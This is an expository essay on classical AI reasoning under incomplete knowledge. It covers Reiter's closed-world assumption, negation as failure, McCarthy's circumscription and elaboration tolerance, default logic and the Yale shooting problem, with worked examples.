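The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *From micro-worlds to knowledge representation* (1981) that micro-worlds are not separable pieces of the everyday world, so researchers could not reach the everyday world by building more of them and joining them up. Suppose a programmer adds trade to the blocks world by giving each block an owner and a price. The program can now record a sale, but when one person hands a block to another, it may be a sale, a loan, a present or a request to hold it for a moment. Telling these apart requires knowledge of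 what people want, what they have promised and how they know each other, which is more than a small world of trade can contain.

Dreyfus (1998), in *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*, discussed the rule that somebody who already has a certain toy will not want another as a present. He observed that the rule is false for dollar bills, marbles and cookies, and that these exceptions have exceptions of their own, such as a person with too many marbles. He described micro-worlds as the field's reaction to such problems, because in a micro-world the solution does not depend on common sense. He said that Minsky had once thought programming common sense would take about 100,000 facts, and a generation later considered AI the hardest problem science had ever undertaken.

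Minsky and Papert had anticipated some of this in 1971, when they wrote that the common-sense knowledge needed to get to the airport or change a tyre could fill a small book. They did not expect new problems to become easy until a program had the breadth of knowledge that a child acquires in elementary school. Their example of the engineer also suggests a reply to Dreyfus, which is that a rigid, frictionless model can be useful to someone who knows when to stop trusting it, even though it is not a separable piece of the real system.

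Much depends on whether a program can also have that knowledge. The engineer recognises an absurd result and knows which model to try next, but Minsky and Papert had no general program for doing this. If the ability requires only a manageable number of further rules, micro-worlds can be worth combining even if they are false in many ways. But if it draws on everything the engineer knows, Dreyfus is right that the small models already depend on the understanding they were supposed to help build. The rule about presents supports Dreyfus's view, though one awkward rule cannot show that no better representation exists.

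He aimed his objection at the hope of building general intelligence, but it also matters for confinement. The blocks world was closed because Winograd had made all of it. Once a programmer extends such a world to cover real shops or real presents, it includes people and objects the programmer did not make, and the programmer can no longer guarantee that nothing is missing.

Winograd was cautious about extending SHRDLU from the beginning. He wrote in his thesis that adding separate facts to a program was comparatively easy, but getting the program to relate new information to what it already had was very difficult. He included statements about liking in the dialogue but deliberately gave them little emphasis. According to *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, he was among the researchers who later abandoned AI as the problem of common-sense knowledge remained unsolved.

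## Reiter's airline database

Raymond Reiter, at the University of British Columbia, defined exactly the convention SHRDLU followed when it answered "no" after failing to prove a statement. Reiter (1977) presented *On Closed World Data Bases* at a workshop in Toulouse. His first example was an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. If the database has no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, Reiter concludes that it does not.

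People who queried databases already reasoned this way. Imielinski credits Reiter with making such hidden assumptions explicit, including the closed-world assumption behind queries in SQL, the standard database language. Reiter also worked out how a program can compute with the closed-world assumption and when it leads to a contradiction.

### Who does not teach B?

Reiter's main example has four teachers, a, b, c and d, and three students, A, B and C. The database has four entries:

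| Teacher | Student |
|---|---|
| a | A |
| b | B |
| c | C |
| a | B |

Suppose a user asks who does not teach B. Most people would answer c and d. Under the open-world assumption there is no answer, because an answer needs a proof and nothing in the table implies that c does not teach B. To get c and d, somebody would have to enter the negative facts too. There are 4 × 3 = 12 teacher-student pairs, so the four positive entries would need eight negative ones.

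Under the closed-world assumption, the answer is {c, d}. The answer also depends on domain closure, since d appears only in the list of teachers and the answer would omit a fifth teacher who was not on that list.

If a database is just a table, it is enough to deny every statement that is not in it. Reiter's databases could also contain rules, so a statement might be absent from the table and still follow from the rest. He therefore defined the assumption in terms of proof. For a database $DB$, the assumption adds the negation of every ground atom, such as "c teaches B", that the database does not prove:

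$$N = \{\neg P(\vec{c}) \;:\; DB \nvdash P(\vec{c})\}$$

where $P$ is any relation, $\vec{c}$ is any list of named objects, and $\nvdash$ means "does not prove". A closed-world answer is one that follows from $DB \cup N$.

With these negations added, every ground atom is either provable or refutable, and either-or answers disappear. Another of Reiter's databases has four people, also called a to d, and a rule that everyone is in one of two cities. Person a is in the first city and b is in the second. In an open world, the best answer to "where is c?" is "in one city or the other". Reiter proved that no closed-world answer has this form.

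### Answering without the list of negations

The set $N$ is usually enormous. Take an airline with 1,000 flights and 200 cities. There are 40 million possible statements that a given flight connects one given city to another, and if each flight has a single route, only 1,000 of them are true. Reiter's principal result was that a program never has to write the other statements down. It can break a query into parts and combine the answers:

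| Query | Closed-world answers |
|---|---|
| A or B | the answers to A together with the answers to B (union) |
| A and B | the answers that A and B share (intersection) |
| not A | all objects of the right type, minus the answers to A (difference) |
| for some y, A | the answers to A, with the column for y removed (projection) |

This leaves only atomic queries, such as "who teaches B?". For these, the closed and open worlds give the same answers, provided that $DB \cup N$ is consistent. $N$ denies every atom that $DB$ cannot prove, so a new proof of one of them would be a contradiction. The program can therefore use ordinary open-world proof on the original database. To find who does not teach B, it proves that a and b teach B and subtracts them from the four teachers, which leaves c and d.

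Reiter also worked through a parts inventory. Acme supplies part p1, AAA supplies widgets w3 and w4, and Foobar supplies all four widgets. A rule adds that anyone who supplies a part supplies its subparts, and the subparts of p1 include p3, w1 and w2. The query asks who supplies some widget that is a subpart of p1 but does not supply p3. The program proceeds as follows:

1. It finds every pair of a supplier and a widget and keeps those in which the widget is a subpart of p1. Acme and Foobar remain, each with w1 and w2.
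2. It removes the widget column, leaving Acme and Foobar.
3. It finds that only Acme supplies p3, and subtracts Acme from the list of all suppliers, leaving Foobar and AAA.
4. It intersects the two results and answers Foobar.

The order of operations matters when a query contains both "some" and "not". Suppose a user asks which teachers have some student they do not teach. The program should subtract the four taught pairs from the twelve possible pairs and then remove the student column, which correctly gives all four teachers. If it removes the column first, it subtracts every teacher who has a student and returns only d, who has none.

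None of this holds in an open world. In the database of two cities, each of the four people is in the first city or the second. But a program that queries each city separately finds only a in the first and only b in the second, so the union of the two answers leaves out c and d.

### When the assumption contradicts the database

The reduction requires $DB \cup N$ to be consistent, and sometimes it isn't. Reiter's example is a database with one statement:

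$$P(a) \lor P(b)$$

Neither $P(a)$ nor $P(b)$ follows from the database, since either $a$ or $b$ might be the only one with the property. The closed-world assumption therefore adds $\neg P(a)$ and $\neg P(b)$, which together contradict the statement $P(a) \lor P(b)$. The same contradiction arises in the database of people and cities, where c is in one of two cities and the assumption adds that c is in neither.

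In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a planner that checked preconditions by proof could then prove the preconditions of every action. Reiter's rule could not simply have been added to the 1971 STRIPS program, because the program's models could contain an "or" of this kind.

Reiter proved that a consistent database of Horn clauses stays consistent under the closed-world assumption. A Horn clause is a statement that has at most one positive part when written as a list of alternatives. Plain facts, prohibitions, and rules that draw a single positive conclusion from any number of conditions are all Horn clauses. The inventory rule about subparts is a Horn clause, but "Everyone is in one city or the other" is not, because it has two positive alternatives.

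Horn clauses are safe because they never leave a choice between atoms. A program can start with the listed facts and add whatever the rules force, one atom at a time, until nothing more follows. *Deductive database theories* (Grant and Minker, 1989) explains that the result is the smallest set of atoms that satisfies the database, and that it contains exactly the atoms the database implies. Denying every other atom therefore causes no contradiction. The database $P(a) \lor P(b)$, however, has two minimal sets, $\{P(a)\}$ and $\{P(b)\}$. They share no atoms, so denying everything outside their intersection leaves the empty set, which does not satisfy the database.

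A Horn database stays consistent under the closed-world assumption, but so do some databases that are not Horn. For example, adding the fact $P(a)$ to the disjunction leaves only one smallest set of true facts, which removes the contradiction. Reiter admitted that he could not describe exactly which databases stay consistent.

In 1982 Jack Minker proposed a repair, the generalised closed-world assumption. Under his rule, an atom is assumed false only if it is false in every minimal model. A minimal model is a set of true atoms that satisfies the database but would no longer do so if any atoms were removed. Suppose the database contains $P(a) \lor P(b)$ and names a third object, $c$. The minimal models are $\{P(a)\}$ and $\{P(b)\}$, so $P(c)$ is assumed false but the other two atoms are left undecided. Minker also gave an equivalent proof-based test. An atom $A$ is not assumed false if the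 database proves "$A$ or $K$" for some $K$, a positive atom or a disjunction of positive atoms, that it cannot prove alone. On Horn databases the generalised rule gives the same results as Reiter's.

Minker's repair is consistent, but it sometimes denies too little. Hernich (2011), in *Answering Non-Monotonic Queries in Relational Data Exchange*, gives an example that can be put in terms of tickets. Suppose every passenger holds some ticket, that ticket is for some flight, and Ann is the only passenger. Nothing suggests that there is a ticket nobody holds. But Ann might hold any ticket, and it might be for any flight, so each pairing of a ticket with a flight occurs in some minimal model. Minker's rule cannot deny any of these pairings, so it allows tickets that nobody holds. A stricter version by Yahya and Henschen accepts only the minimal models. This removes the unheld tickets, but if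 the database states that Ann holds two or three tickets, the stricter rule concludes that she holds exactly two. Once a database contains an "or", it is no longer obvious which facts its author meant to leave out. Kong, Williams and Chen (1994), in *The indefinite closed world assumption*, also found "serious shortcomings" in both versions and proposed another.

### Negation in PLANNER and Prolog

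Reiter remarked that his definition was closely related to negation in the programming languages Prolog and PLANNER (which Winograd had used for SHRDLU). In both, "not" means "not provable". According to *About negation-as-failure and the informal semantics of Logic Programming* (Denecker, Truszczynski and Vennekens, 2017), the Prolog system developed in Marseille already had such a rule by 1975, and Reiter's idea arose independently in work on databases. The rule, negation as failure, lets a program conclude "not A" when its attempts to prove A fail. Its conclusions often looked right, but at first it had no logical justification, because people read a Prolog program as a set of Horn clauses with positive conclusions, which never imply a negative statement.

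Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, justified negation as failure by treating each definition in a program as complete. If a program's only rule for grandparents is that someone is a grandparent if they are a parent of a parent, Clark reads the "if" as "if and only if". He called the result the completed database and showed that it implies every negative fact obtained by negation as failure. Jaffar and colleagues (1983), in *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule*, proved the converse for Horn programs.

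Negation as failure is still weaker than Reiter's assumption. Suppose each of two guests will come to a party if the other does. It can't be proved that either guest will come, so the closed-world assumption implies that neither will. A program using negation as failure checks each guest by checking the other, so it loops forever and reaches no conclusion. Clark's completed database doesn't imply that they will stay away either, because the two rules are also satisfied if both guests come.

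Negation as failure also has difficulty with the query about the teachers. To find someone who does not teach B, the program tries to prove that someone does. It finds that a does, so the negated query fails and the program returns no names. Grant and Minker explain that systems avoid this error by not applying the rule to a condition that still contains a variable. A program can get the right answer by testing each teacher's name separately.

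Researchers also disagree about what "not" means in these languages. Clark took it to mean "false", while others read it as "not known". Denecker and colleagues repeat an example in which a school interviews a student if it can establish neither that the student is eligible for a scholarship nor that the student is ineligible. Brit belongs to a minority, so fair grades would be enough for eligibility, but the school has no record of Brit's grades. On the "not known" reading, Brit gets an interview. If the school applied Reiter's assumption to eligibility, it would conclude from the missing proof that Brit is ineligible, and there would be no reason for an interview.

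### Storage, knowledge or restraint

Reiter favored leaving negative facts out of a database because they generally far outnumber positive ones, so entering all of them "may well be unfeasible". He noted that this presumes total knowledge of the domain, a condition he thought most applications met. Someone unsure whether a teaches C could not use the convention, because the missing entry would count as a no.

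People omit negative facts to save storage, but saving storage does not make those facts true. Even if storage were unlimited and a clerk typed in all eight negative entries about the teachers, the database would give the same answers. The clerk would need the same knowledge to type the entries as to leave them out and treat them as false. Denecker and colleagues make the general point that failure to prove a statement guarantees that it is false when the theory is complete about statements of that kind. The assumption is therefore best understood as a claim about knowledge, which people make because it saves them work. The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* names the assumption after the knowledge it requires and notes that it makes a domain simpler to represent.

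Whether the claim is true depends a good deal on who keeps the database. An airline decides which flights it operates, so its own timetable is unlikely to omit one, but a travel agent's old copy is less reliable. Nobody has this control over the semantic web, a project to publish data that programs can combine, because anyone can publish another fact. Its main logics make the open-world assumption, but *Towards A More Reasonable Semantic Web* (2024) reports that this choice is controversial, partly because newer tools such as SHACL, a language for constraints on data, seem to need a closed world.

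A database can also allow for known gaps. Minker and Donald Perlis devised "protected" databases, in which the author marks individual atoms that the program must not assume false. If the author protects "a teaches C", the answer to "who does not teach C?" changes from a, b and d to b and d.

Reiter's system answered questions and took no actions, and he did not present the assumption as a limit on what a system may do. His results also suggest that it would be a poor restraint on a planner. Suppose a planner uses a consistent Horn database to check positive and negative preconditions. Applying the assumption does not affect the positive ones, because atomic queries have the same answers either way. The negative ones become easier to satisfy, since "the door is not locked" is now provable whenever the database does not imply that the door is locked. In any given state, the planner will accept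 every action it would accept if it required open-world proofs, and possibly more.

Under the closed-world assumption, the planner concludes that there is no flight from Vancouver to Toulouse, so it has no reason to investigate. If it treated the flight's existence as unknown, it could include a call to the airline in its plan.

A missing entry does restrict someone in another example from Denecker and colleagues. One agent owns a file, and agents with access can delegate it to others or block them. An agent has access only if an unblocked chain of delegations leads to it from the owner, so an agent that no one has delegated to has none. The records determine who has permission, much as SHRDLU's database determined where the blocks were, so an omission cannot be a mistake about some further fact. But the inference shows only that the agent lacks permission. To keep the agent out, another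 program has to check the records and refuse to open the file.

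## The missionaries and cannibals puzzle and circumscription

Reiter's rule closes every relation in a database and assumes that whoever keeps the database knows all the facts. McCarthy wanted a program to be able to close one part of its description as a guess and reopen it when a new fact turned up. His rule, circumscription, lets a program conjecture that the only things with a property are those it can show to have it. *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1977) describes circumscription in a section heading as "a way of jumping to conclusions", and *Circumscription* (McCarthy, 1980) gives the full account.

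### Bridges, oars and sea monsters

McCarthy's main example is an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals come to a river and find a rowboat that seats two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they will eat them. How can all six cross?

Saul Amarel, an AI researcher, had represented each state of the puzzle by three digits, for the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle starts at 331 and ends at 000, and one solution is

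$$331 \to 220 \to 321 \to 300 \to 311 \to 110 \to 221 \to 020 \to 031 \to 010 \to 021 \to 000$$

First a missionary and a cannibal row over, then the missionary rows back, and so on. There are only 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations of digits, so the search is easy. McCarthy was interested in what justifies replacing the story with these digits in the first place.

McCarthy imagines giving the missionaries and cannibals puzzle to a man who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. You object that nobody mentioned a bridge, and he replies that nobody said there wasn't one. When you rule out bridges, he proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse. You give up and tell him the solution. He complains that the boat might leak or have no oars, and once you fix that, he worries that a sea monster will swallow it. Translating the puzzle into first-order logic doesn't help, because the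 translation is consistent with both the bridge and the monster.

The bridge and the helicopter are extra ways to cross, so ruling them out leaves fewer plans to consider. Unless the solver also rules out leaks and monsters, it cannot conclude that any plan works.

The worries about the boat illustrate the qualification problem, the difficulty of stating all the conditions an action needs to succeed. Crossing in a rowboat requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and fit each other. Someone can always think of another condition, and the longer the list grows, the harder the rule is to apply. McCarthy and Hayes had already encountered this problem in 1969, when they gave an open-ended list of ways a telephone call can fail.

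McCarthy called it cheating to fix the puzzle by adding that the boat is the only way across and that nothing can go wrong with it, because people solve the puzzle without these additions. He also rejected the suggestion that a program should treat a bridge as improbable. He doubted that such an artificial situation has a probability, and he pointed out that people settle on the normal reading before a bridge or a sea monster occurs to them.

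### Closing one property

Suppose $A$ is the program's description and $P$ is the property that it wants to close. Let $\Phi$ be any property that the program can express, and let $A(\Phi)$ be the description with $\Phi$ in place of $P$ throughout. The circumscription of $P$ in $A$ is

$$\big[A(\Phi) \land \forall x\,(\Phi(x) \rightarrow P(x))\big] \rightarrow \forall x\,(P(x) \rightarrow \Phi(x))$$

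In words, if $\Phi$ satisfies every condition the description places on $P$, and everything with $\Phi$ also has $P$, then everything with $P$ has $\Phi$, so the two coincide. $P$ therefore applies to no more things than the description requires. The formula is a schema, which gives a separate sentence for each choice of $\Phi$, and finding a useful choice takes some thought.

Take the description "a is a block, b is a block, and c is a block". To show that these are the only blocks:

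1. Choose $\Phi(x)$ to mean "x is a, b or c".
2. Check the first condition by putting $\Phi$ into the description. It now states that a is a, b or c, that b is a, b or c, and that c is a, b or c, all of which is true.
3. Check the second condition, that anything which is a, b or c is a block. This follows from the original description.
4. Conclude that every block is a, b or c.

A narrower choice, "x is a or b", fails at step 2 because c would have to be a or b. A wider one that includes d fails at step 3 because nothing implies that d is a block. Adding "d is a block" to the description makes the original choice fail at step 2, and the program can no longer draw its conclusion. The conclusion also doesn't settle how many blocks there are, since "a" and "b" could name the same block, so McCarthy had to treat unique names separately.

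The same argument rules out a bridge. Let $P$ be "is a bridge" and let $\Phi$ be a property that nothing has. The description of the puzzle does not mention bridges, so substituting $\Phi$ for $P$ leaves it unchanged, and the first condition is true. The second is true because nothing has $\Phi$. It follows that every bridge has $\Phi$, so there are no bridges.

If the sentence "there is a bridge a mile upstream" is added to the description, the substitution turns it into the claim that something upstream has $\Phi$, which is false. The first condition then fails, so the program can no longer conclude that there is no bridge, and it can plan a crossing on foot. The description never included the sentence "there is no bridge", so nothing has to be deleted from it.

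### Minimal models and the disjunction

The schema has a counterpart in minimal models, which Minker also used in his repair of Reiter's rule. McCarthy compares only models that contain the same objects and agree on everything except $P$. One model is smaller than another if the things with $P$ in the first are some but not all of the things with $P$ in the second. Suppose the objects are a, b, c and a table. The description of the three blocks is true in a model where the table is a fourth block, but it is also true in a smaller model where only a, b and c are blocks, and that smaller model is minimal.

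McCarthy proved that everything the schema yields is true in every minimal model. If $\Phi$ meets both conditions in a minimal model, then everything with $\Phi$ has $P$, by the second condition. If something had $P$ without having $\Phi$, we could reinterpret $P$ as $\Phi$ and get a smaller model in which the description was still true. That is impossible because the model is minimal, so everything with $P$ has $\Phi$.

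Circumscription also copes with the disjunction that made Reiter's rule contradict its own database. Suppose the program knows only that a is a block or b is a block:

- Choosing "x is a" for $\Phi$ meets the first condition, because a is a. The second condition is that a is a block. The result is that if a is a block, it is the only one.
- Choosing "x is b" gives the matching result for b.
- Since at least one of them is a block, either a is the only block or b is.

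This is consistent because of the schema's second condition, which McCarthy added after Ashok Chandra and Patrick Hayes suggested it in 1979. Without it, the first choice would show outright that a is the only block and the second that b is, which can't both be true if a and b are different.

Circumscription goes further than Minker's repair, which leaves both atoms undecided. If a and b are different, circumscription implies that they are not both blocks. An author who wrote "or" and meant "or both" would get a wrong answer, as with Ann's two or three tickets.

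McCarthy noted that circumscription also differs from systems that apply a default to one object at a time. Such a system can infer that each known block is not on A, but it cannot infer that there are no blocks on A. Circumscription can support this general conclusion because it applies to all objects, whether or not they are named.

An earlier version, domain circumscription, is the conjecture that the known objects are the only ones that exist. Its minimal models are those from which no object can be removed without violating the axioms. Domain closure thus becomes a guess that a program can withdraw, rather than a fixed assumption. McCarthy showed that the later version covers domain circumscription too, if one adds a property that every object has and circumscribes that property.

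A program can describe the same stack of blocks with the relation "on", with "above", or with heights and positions, and McCarthy warned that circumscription gives different results in each case. The limits of the closed world therefore depend partly on the vocabulary the program's author chose.

### What might prevent a move

McCarthy anticipated the objection that if circumscription rules out a bridge because nobody mentioned one, it should also rule out oars, which would make the boat useless. He answered by expressing the common-sense knowledge as a rule that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and then circumscribing "prevents". Unless the facts imply that something prevents the crossing, circumscription yields the conjecture that nothing does. This approach requires treating things like "a lack of oars" as objects.

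He worked this out for a program that wants to move block A onto block C. It knows three kinds of obstacle: one of the two is not a block, one of them has something on top, or A is too heavy. Circumscribing "prevents" gives the conjecture that there is no fourth kind. The program still has to exclude the three that it knows about:

- The description states that A and C are blocks.
- The only statement about what rests on what is that A is on B. Circumscribing "on" gives the conjecture that nothing else rests on anything, so A and C have clear tops.
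- The description may state that A is not too heavy. If it doesn't, the program can conjecture this too, on the assumption that the facts would have shown otherwise.

A single move can therefore depend on three guesses. The program will attempt the move even if someone has glued A to B. McCarthy acknowledged that the conclusion is only as reliable as the program's search for relevant facts.

### Minimising abnormality

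McCarthy (1986), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, presented a more general version and mostly used it to minimise one property, abnormality. The program assumes that things are only as abnormal as the facts require. A 1985 draft of the paper explains that everything is abnormal in some way, so McCarthy divided abnormality into numbered aspects. A bird that cannot fly can then still count as normal in having feathers. His worked example has five facts:

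- Things do not fly unless they are abnormal in aspect 1.
- Birds are abnormal in aspect 1.
- Birds fly unless they are abnormal in aspect 2.
- Ostriches are abnormal in aspect 2.
- Ostriches do not fly unless they are abnormal in aspect 3.

These facts make every bird abnormal in aspect 1 and every ostrich abnormal in aspect 2, but nothing has to be abnormal in aspect 3. If the program assumes no further abnormality, it can conclude that the things that fly are exactly the birds that are not ostriches. The rules still allow a flying ostrich, so one can be added without rewriting them.

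The designer also has to specify what the program may adjust to keep abnormality low. In this example, it may adjust which things fly, but not which things are birds or ostriches. If it could adjust those too, it would avoid abnormal birds by concluding that there are no birds. McCarthy listed a milder case among the "unwanted conclusions" of his method, in which a program concludes that there are no ostriches because nobody has mentioned one. He also found cases where the program couldn't choose between two abnormalities, and he proposed giving some aspects priority over others.

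McCarthy also applied circumscription to actions. A block keeps its position and colour through an event unless it is abnormal with respect to that event, and moving a block makes its position abnormal. He intended this as a revisable counterpart to the STRIPS assumption, but minimising abnormality over time gave wrong answers in the Yale shooting problem.

None of this reduced the computation that reasoning required. According to the draft, no problem-solving program used circumscription yet. McCarthy checked the bird example in 21 steps with an interactive theorem prover, but he had to supply the circumscription formula and the right substitutions himself. Fikes and Nilsson had treated the listed effects of actions as complete to speed up a search, whereas McCarthy wanted to justify conclusions that people draw but ordinary logic does not support. Easier computation was at most a later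 benefit, since a program that has ruled out bridges and monsters can then search Amarel's 32 states.

### Can a conjecture confine a planner?

McCarthy described the results of circumscription as conjectures that the program has taken all the relevant facts into account and that the only relevant objects are those the facts imply. A program might carry out a plan based on these conjectures at once, while a more cautious one would first look for facts that might require changing the plan.

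McCarthy distinguished the puzzle from a real river crossing well before he formalized circumscription. His draft *Representation of the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem* (1972) contrasts someone reading the puzzle with someone the missionaries ask for advice. The adviser would be inclined to ask whether there is a bridge, while the reader would think the question against the spirit of the puzzle. In 1980 he made the same distinction for circumscription, which seems to be a rule of inference in puzzles because by convention nothing relevant is missing, but "in life it is a rule of conjecture".

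A boundary that can be revised can still confine, depending on what it takes to open it. A locked door confines a robot even though the caretaker has a key, because the door stays locked when the robot detects something useful on the other side. By contrast, the program drops its conjecture that there is no bridge as soon as it learns of one, and it can then use the bridge without anyone's permission. A rule against using bridges would begin to matter only once there was a bridge to use.

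Until then, the conjecture keeps the bridge out of the program's plans. A designer could prolong this by controlling which facts reach the program, but then that control would be what confines the program. Such control would also conflict with the cautious behaviour McCarthy described, which is to look for more facts.

Applying the closure to obstacles lets the program act in more cases, as Reiter's rule does with negative preconditions. A program that assumes nothing prevents the crossing will launch the boat, but it will stop if it is told of a leak.

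The 1985 draft lists seven uses of non-monotonic reasoning, and one of them, representing a policy, comes closer to a restraint. McCarthy's example, which he took from Jon Doyle, is that a meeting will be on Wednesday unless someone explicitly decides otherwise. Only a decision can change this, because it isn't a guess about the facts. A designer could likewise write a rule that an action is forbidden unless somebody has decided to permit it. Discovering a bridge would not cancel that rule. But the rule would restrain the program because it is about permission and is enforced, and a designer could write it without circumscription.

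McCarthy did not propose such a use. The other six uses concern communication, databases, conjecture, rough probabilities, reasoning about one's own knowledge, and common-sense physics and psychology. In communication, for example, someone who orders a bird cage need not mention that the bird can fly, and can refuse to pay if the cage has no top. He also saw it as an advantage of circumscription that "there is no fixed space of all possibilities", so the axioms need not change when someone discovers a new case. This is hard to reconcile with wanting to keep the program inside a fixed set of options.

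### Making the puzzle easy to widen

Amarel's digits already set a much firmer boundary. A program limited to those states and the five possible boatloads cannot consider a bridge, and its user cannot tell it about one. McCarthy regarded this as a defect. *Notes on Elaboration Tolerance* (McCarthy, 1988) was his first attempt to treat the alternative, elaboration tolerance, systematically. Elaboration tolerance is the ability to accept changes to a representation without starting again, ideally by adding a few sentences.

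In *Elaboration Tolerance*, McCarthy (2003) tried the idea on about 20 variants of the puzzle. One variant has an oar on each bank. One person can row with a single oar, but a boat with two people needs both. A human sees at once that a cannibal can row across alone, collect the second oar and come back, after which the original solution works. Amarel's three digits cannot represent the oars, so a programmer would have to redesign the states. In a more flexible logic, the programmer would only have to add a condition for rowing, an action for picking up an oar, and the positions of the oars.

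Another variant allows three missionaries who are alone with a cannibal to convert him. This breaks an easily overlooked assumption in Amarel's representation, which finds the number of missionaries on the far bank by subtracting the number on the near bank from three. McCarthy jokingly called this assumption a "law of conservation of missionaries". A logic that treats missionaries and cannibals as permanently separate types would have the same problem.

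McCarthy called it "brain surgery" when a programmer has to find and rewrite existing sentences to add a new fact. His own formulas sometimes needed it, and he admitted he did not know how to write a version that tolerated most of his variants of the puzzle. Other papers also used his list of variants as a test. *Elaboration Tolerance Through Object-Orientation* (2004) applied ideas from object-oriented programming to 19 of them.

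Widening a representation can slow the search for a plan, which McCarthy illustrated with hats. Suppose all six travellers wear different hats and can exchange them. Every exchange is now a possible action, and a simple search could waste a great deal of time on them. McCarthy wanted to be able to tell the program to look for a solution without hat changes, so that it would find one as easily as if nobody had mentioned hats. This instruction limits the plans the program considers to save effort. He also wanted to be able to lift the restriction, because hats could matter in a further variant where the largest cannibal will not eat the smallest missionary if he is wearing the largest missionary's hat.

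## The Yale shooting problem and default reasoning about change

While McCarthy was developing circumscription, Reiter used rules of inference to handle the same kind of guess. His 1978 paper *On Reasoning by Default* gives examples from AI in which a program draws a conclusion because it has failed to derive anything to the contrary. In one, a travel program assumes that a customer lives in Palo Alto. Reiter pointed out that a blank entry for the customer's home town does not justify this assumption. If the program also has a rule that people live in the city where their employer is located, it has to try that rule first and assume Palo Alto only if the attempt fails.

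Reiter's examples of defaults included the closed-world assumption and the STRIPS assumption, which he described as roughly dual. Under the closed-world assumption, a program treats any fact it cannot prove as false, so negative facts don't have to be listed. The STRIPS assumption removes the need for frame axioms by letting the program assume that a fact still holds after an action unless it can prove otherwise. Reiter's general reason for studying defaults was that we normally have to act on incomplete knowledge.

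The rules in the 1978 paper had a serious flaw, which Erik Sandewall had noticed in 1972. Suppose one rule lets a program conclude B if A is not provable, and another lets it conclude A if B is not provable. A program that tries the first rule first concludes B, which blocks the second rule, while a program that starts with the second rule concludes A. Reiter considered it unacceptable for the conclusions to depend on the order in which a program applied the rules.

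### Default rules and extensions

His remedy was default logic, which Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, set out in a technical report and published in a journal the following year. A default rule has the form

$$\frac{A : B}{C}$$

and means that if A is believed, and B is consistent with what is believed, then C may be concluded. With $do(a,s)$ for the situation that results from doing action $a$ in situation $s$, the two closures become

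$$\frac{\;:\ \neg P(x)}{\neg P(x)} \qquad\qquad \frac{F(s) : F(do(a,s))}{F(do(a,s))}$$

The rule on the left is the closed-world assumption for a relation $P$. The rule on the right lets a fluent $F$ stay true after an action as long as nothing contradicts this.

"Consistent with what is believed" is circular, because the beliefs include the conclusions of the defaults themselves. Reiter dealt with this by testing whole sets of beliefs. Take a candidate set $S$ and use it only for checking consistency. Let $\Gamma(S)$ be the smallest set that contains the known facts, contains everything that follows from its own members, and contains the conclusion of each default whose A is in the set and whose B is consistent with $S$. The candidate is an extension if it reproduces itself:

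$$E = \Gamma(E)$$

Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, give an example in which Jones is a professor and professors normally teach. The set containing only "Jones is a professor" is not an extension, because nothing in it rules out her teaching, so the default adds "Jones teaches". The set containing both statements is the only extension, because the facts and the default together produce exactly that set. If Jones is also a department chair, and chairs never teach, the only extension has her not teaching. But if chairs just normally do not teach, there are two extensions, one in which she teaches and one in which she doesn't.

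When there are several extensions, a program can reason sceptically, accepting only what is true in all of them, or credulously, accepting anything that is true in at least one. A sceptical program draws no conclusion about whether Jones teaches. Some sets of rules have no extension. For example, a rule that allows the conclusion "a" whenever "not a" is consistent removes its own justification when applied.

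Default logic also avoids the contradiction that Reiter's closed-world rule produces when a database contains only "$P(a)$ or $P(b)$". Once a program assumes that $P(a)$ is false, $P(b)$ follows, so the default no longer applies to $P(b)$. Assuming that $P(b)$ is false first gives $P(a)$ instead, so there are two extensions, one with only $P(b)$ and another with only $P(a)$.

Defaults reduce how much has to be written down, but they do not always make reasoning easier. In first-order classical logic, a program can eventually find a proof of anything that follows from the premises. Brewka and colleagues explain that first-order default logic lacks even this guarantee, because checking consistency means establishing that no proof exists. Reiter acknowledged in 1978 that there might be no algorithm for telling whether a default applied. He also wrote that realistic domains would need many kinds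 of default at once, and that researchers did not yet understand how these would interact.

### Load, wait, shoot

By the mid-1980s, many researchers expected non-monotonic logic to solve the frame problem. In *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, Hanks and McDermott (1986) complained that logicians studied the logics' technical details while practitioners relied on intuition about what default rules meant. Few people checked whether the logics gave the intended answers to practical problems. Hanks and McDermott, who worked at Yale, used a small problem to test circumscription, Reiter's default logic and a third logic that McDermott had helped develop.

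In the problem, somebody loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person who was alive at the start. The question is whether the person is alive afterwards. Hanks and McDermott wrote four axioms, using McCarthy's idea of abnormality:

1. The person is alive in the initial situation, $S_0$.
2. After a loading action, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded, shooting it is abnormal with respect to the person staying alive, and the person is dead afterwards.
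4. Any fact that is true before an event is still true afterwards, unless the event is abnormal with respect to that fact.

No axiom describes any effect of waiting. The authors therefore intended everything to stay the same while the person with the gun waits, and they expected the person to die. Circumscribing abnormality gives two minimal models, however:

| Situation | Expected outcome | Unexpected outcome |
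|---|---|---|
| $S_0$, at the start | alive | alive |
| $S_1$, after loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| $S_2$, after waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| $S_3$, after shooting | dead, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| The one abnormality | shooting ends the person's life | waiting unloads the gun |

Every model has at least one abnormality. The gun is loaded in $S_1$. If it is still loaded in $S_2$, axiom 3 makes the shooting abnormal; otherwise, axiom 4 makes the waiting abnormal. A model with only one of these abnormalities is therefore minimal, and since neither abnormality contains the other, circumscription gives no basis for choosing between the models.

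The models correspond to two directions of reasoning. Working forwards, one assumes that waiting is normal and deduces that the gun is still loaded, so the shot must be abnormal. Working backwards, one assumes that the shot is normal and deduces that the gun was not loaded. Waiting must then have unloaded it, which is abnormal.

Circumscription yields only what is true in both models, so it doesn't settle whether the person is alive or dead in $S_3$. A planner using these axioms could not prove that loading, waiting and shooting would kill the person. It could prove this for loading and shooting without the wait, because axioms 2 and 3 are then sufficient.

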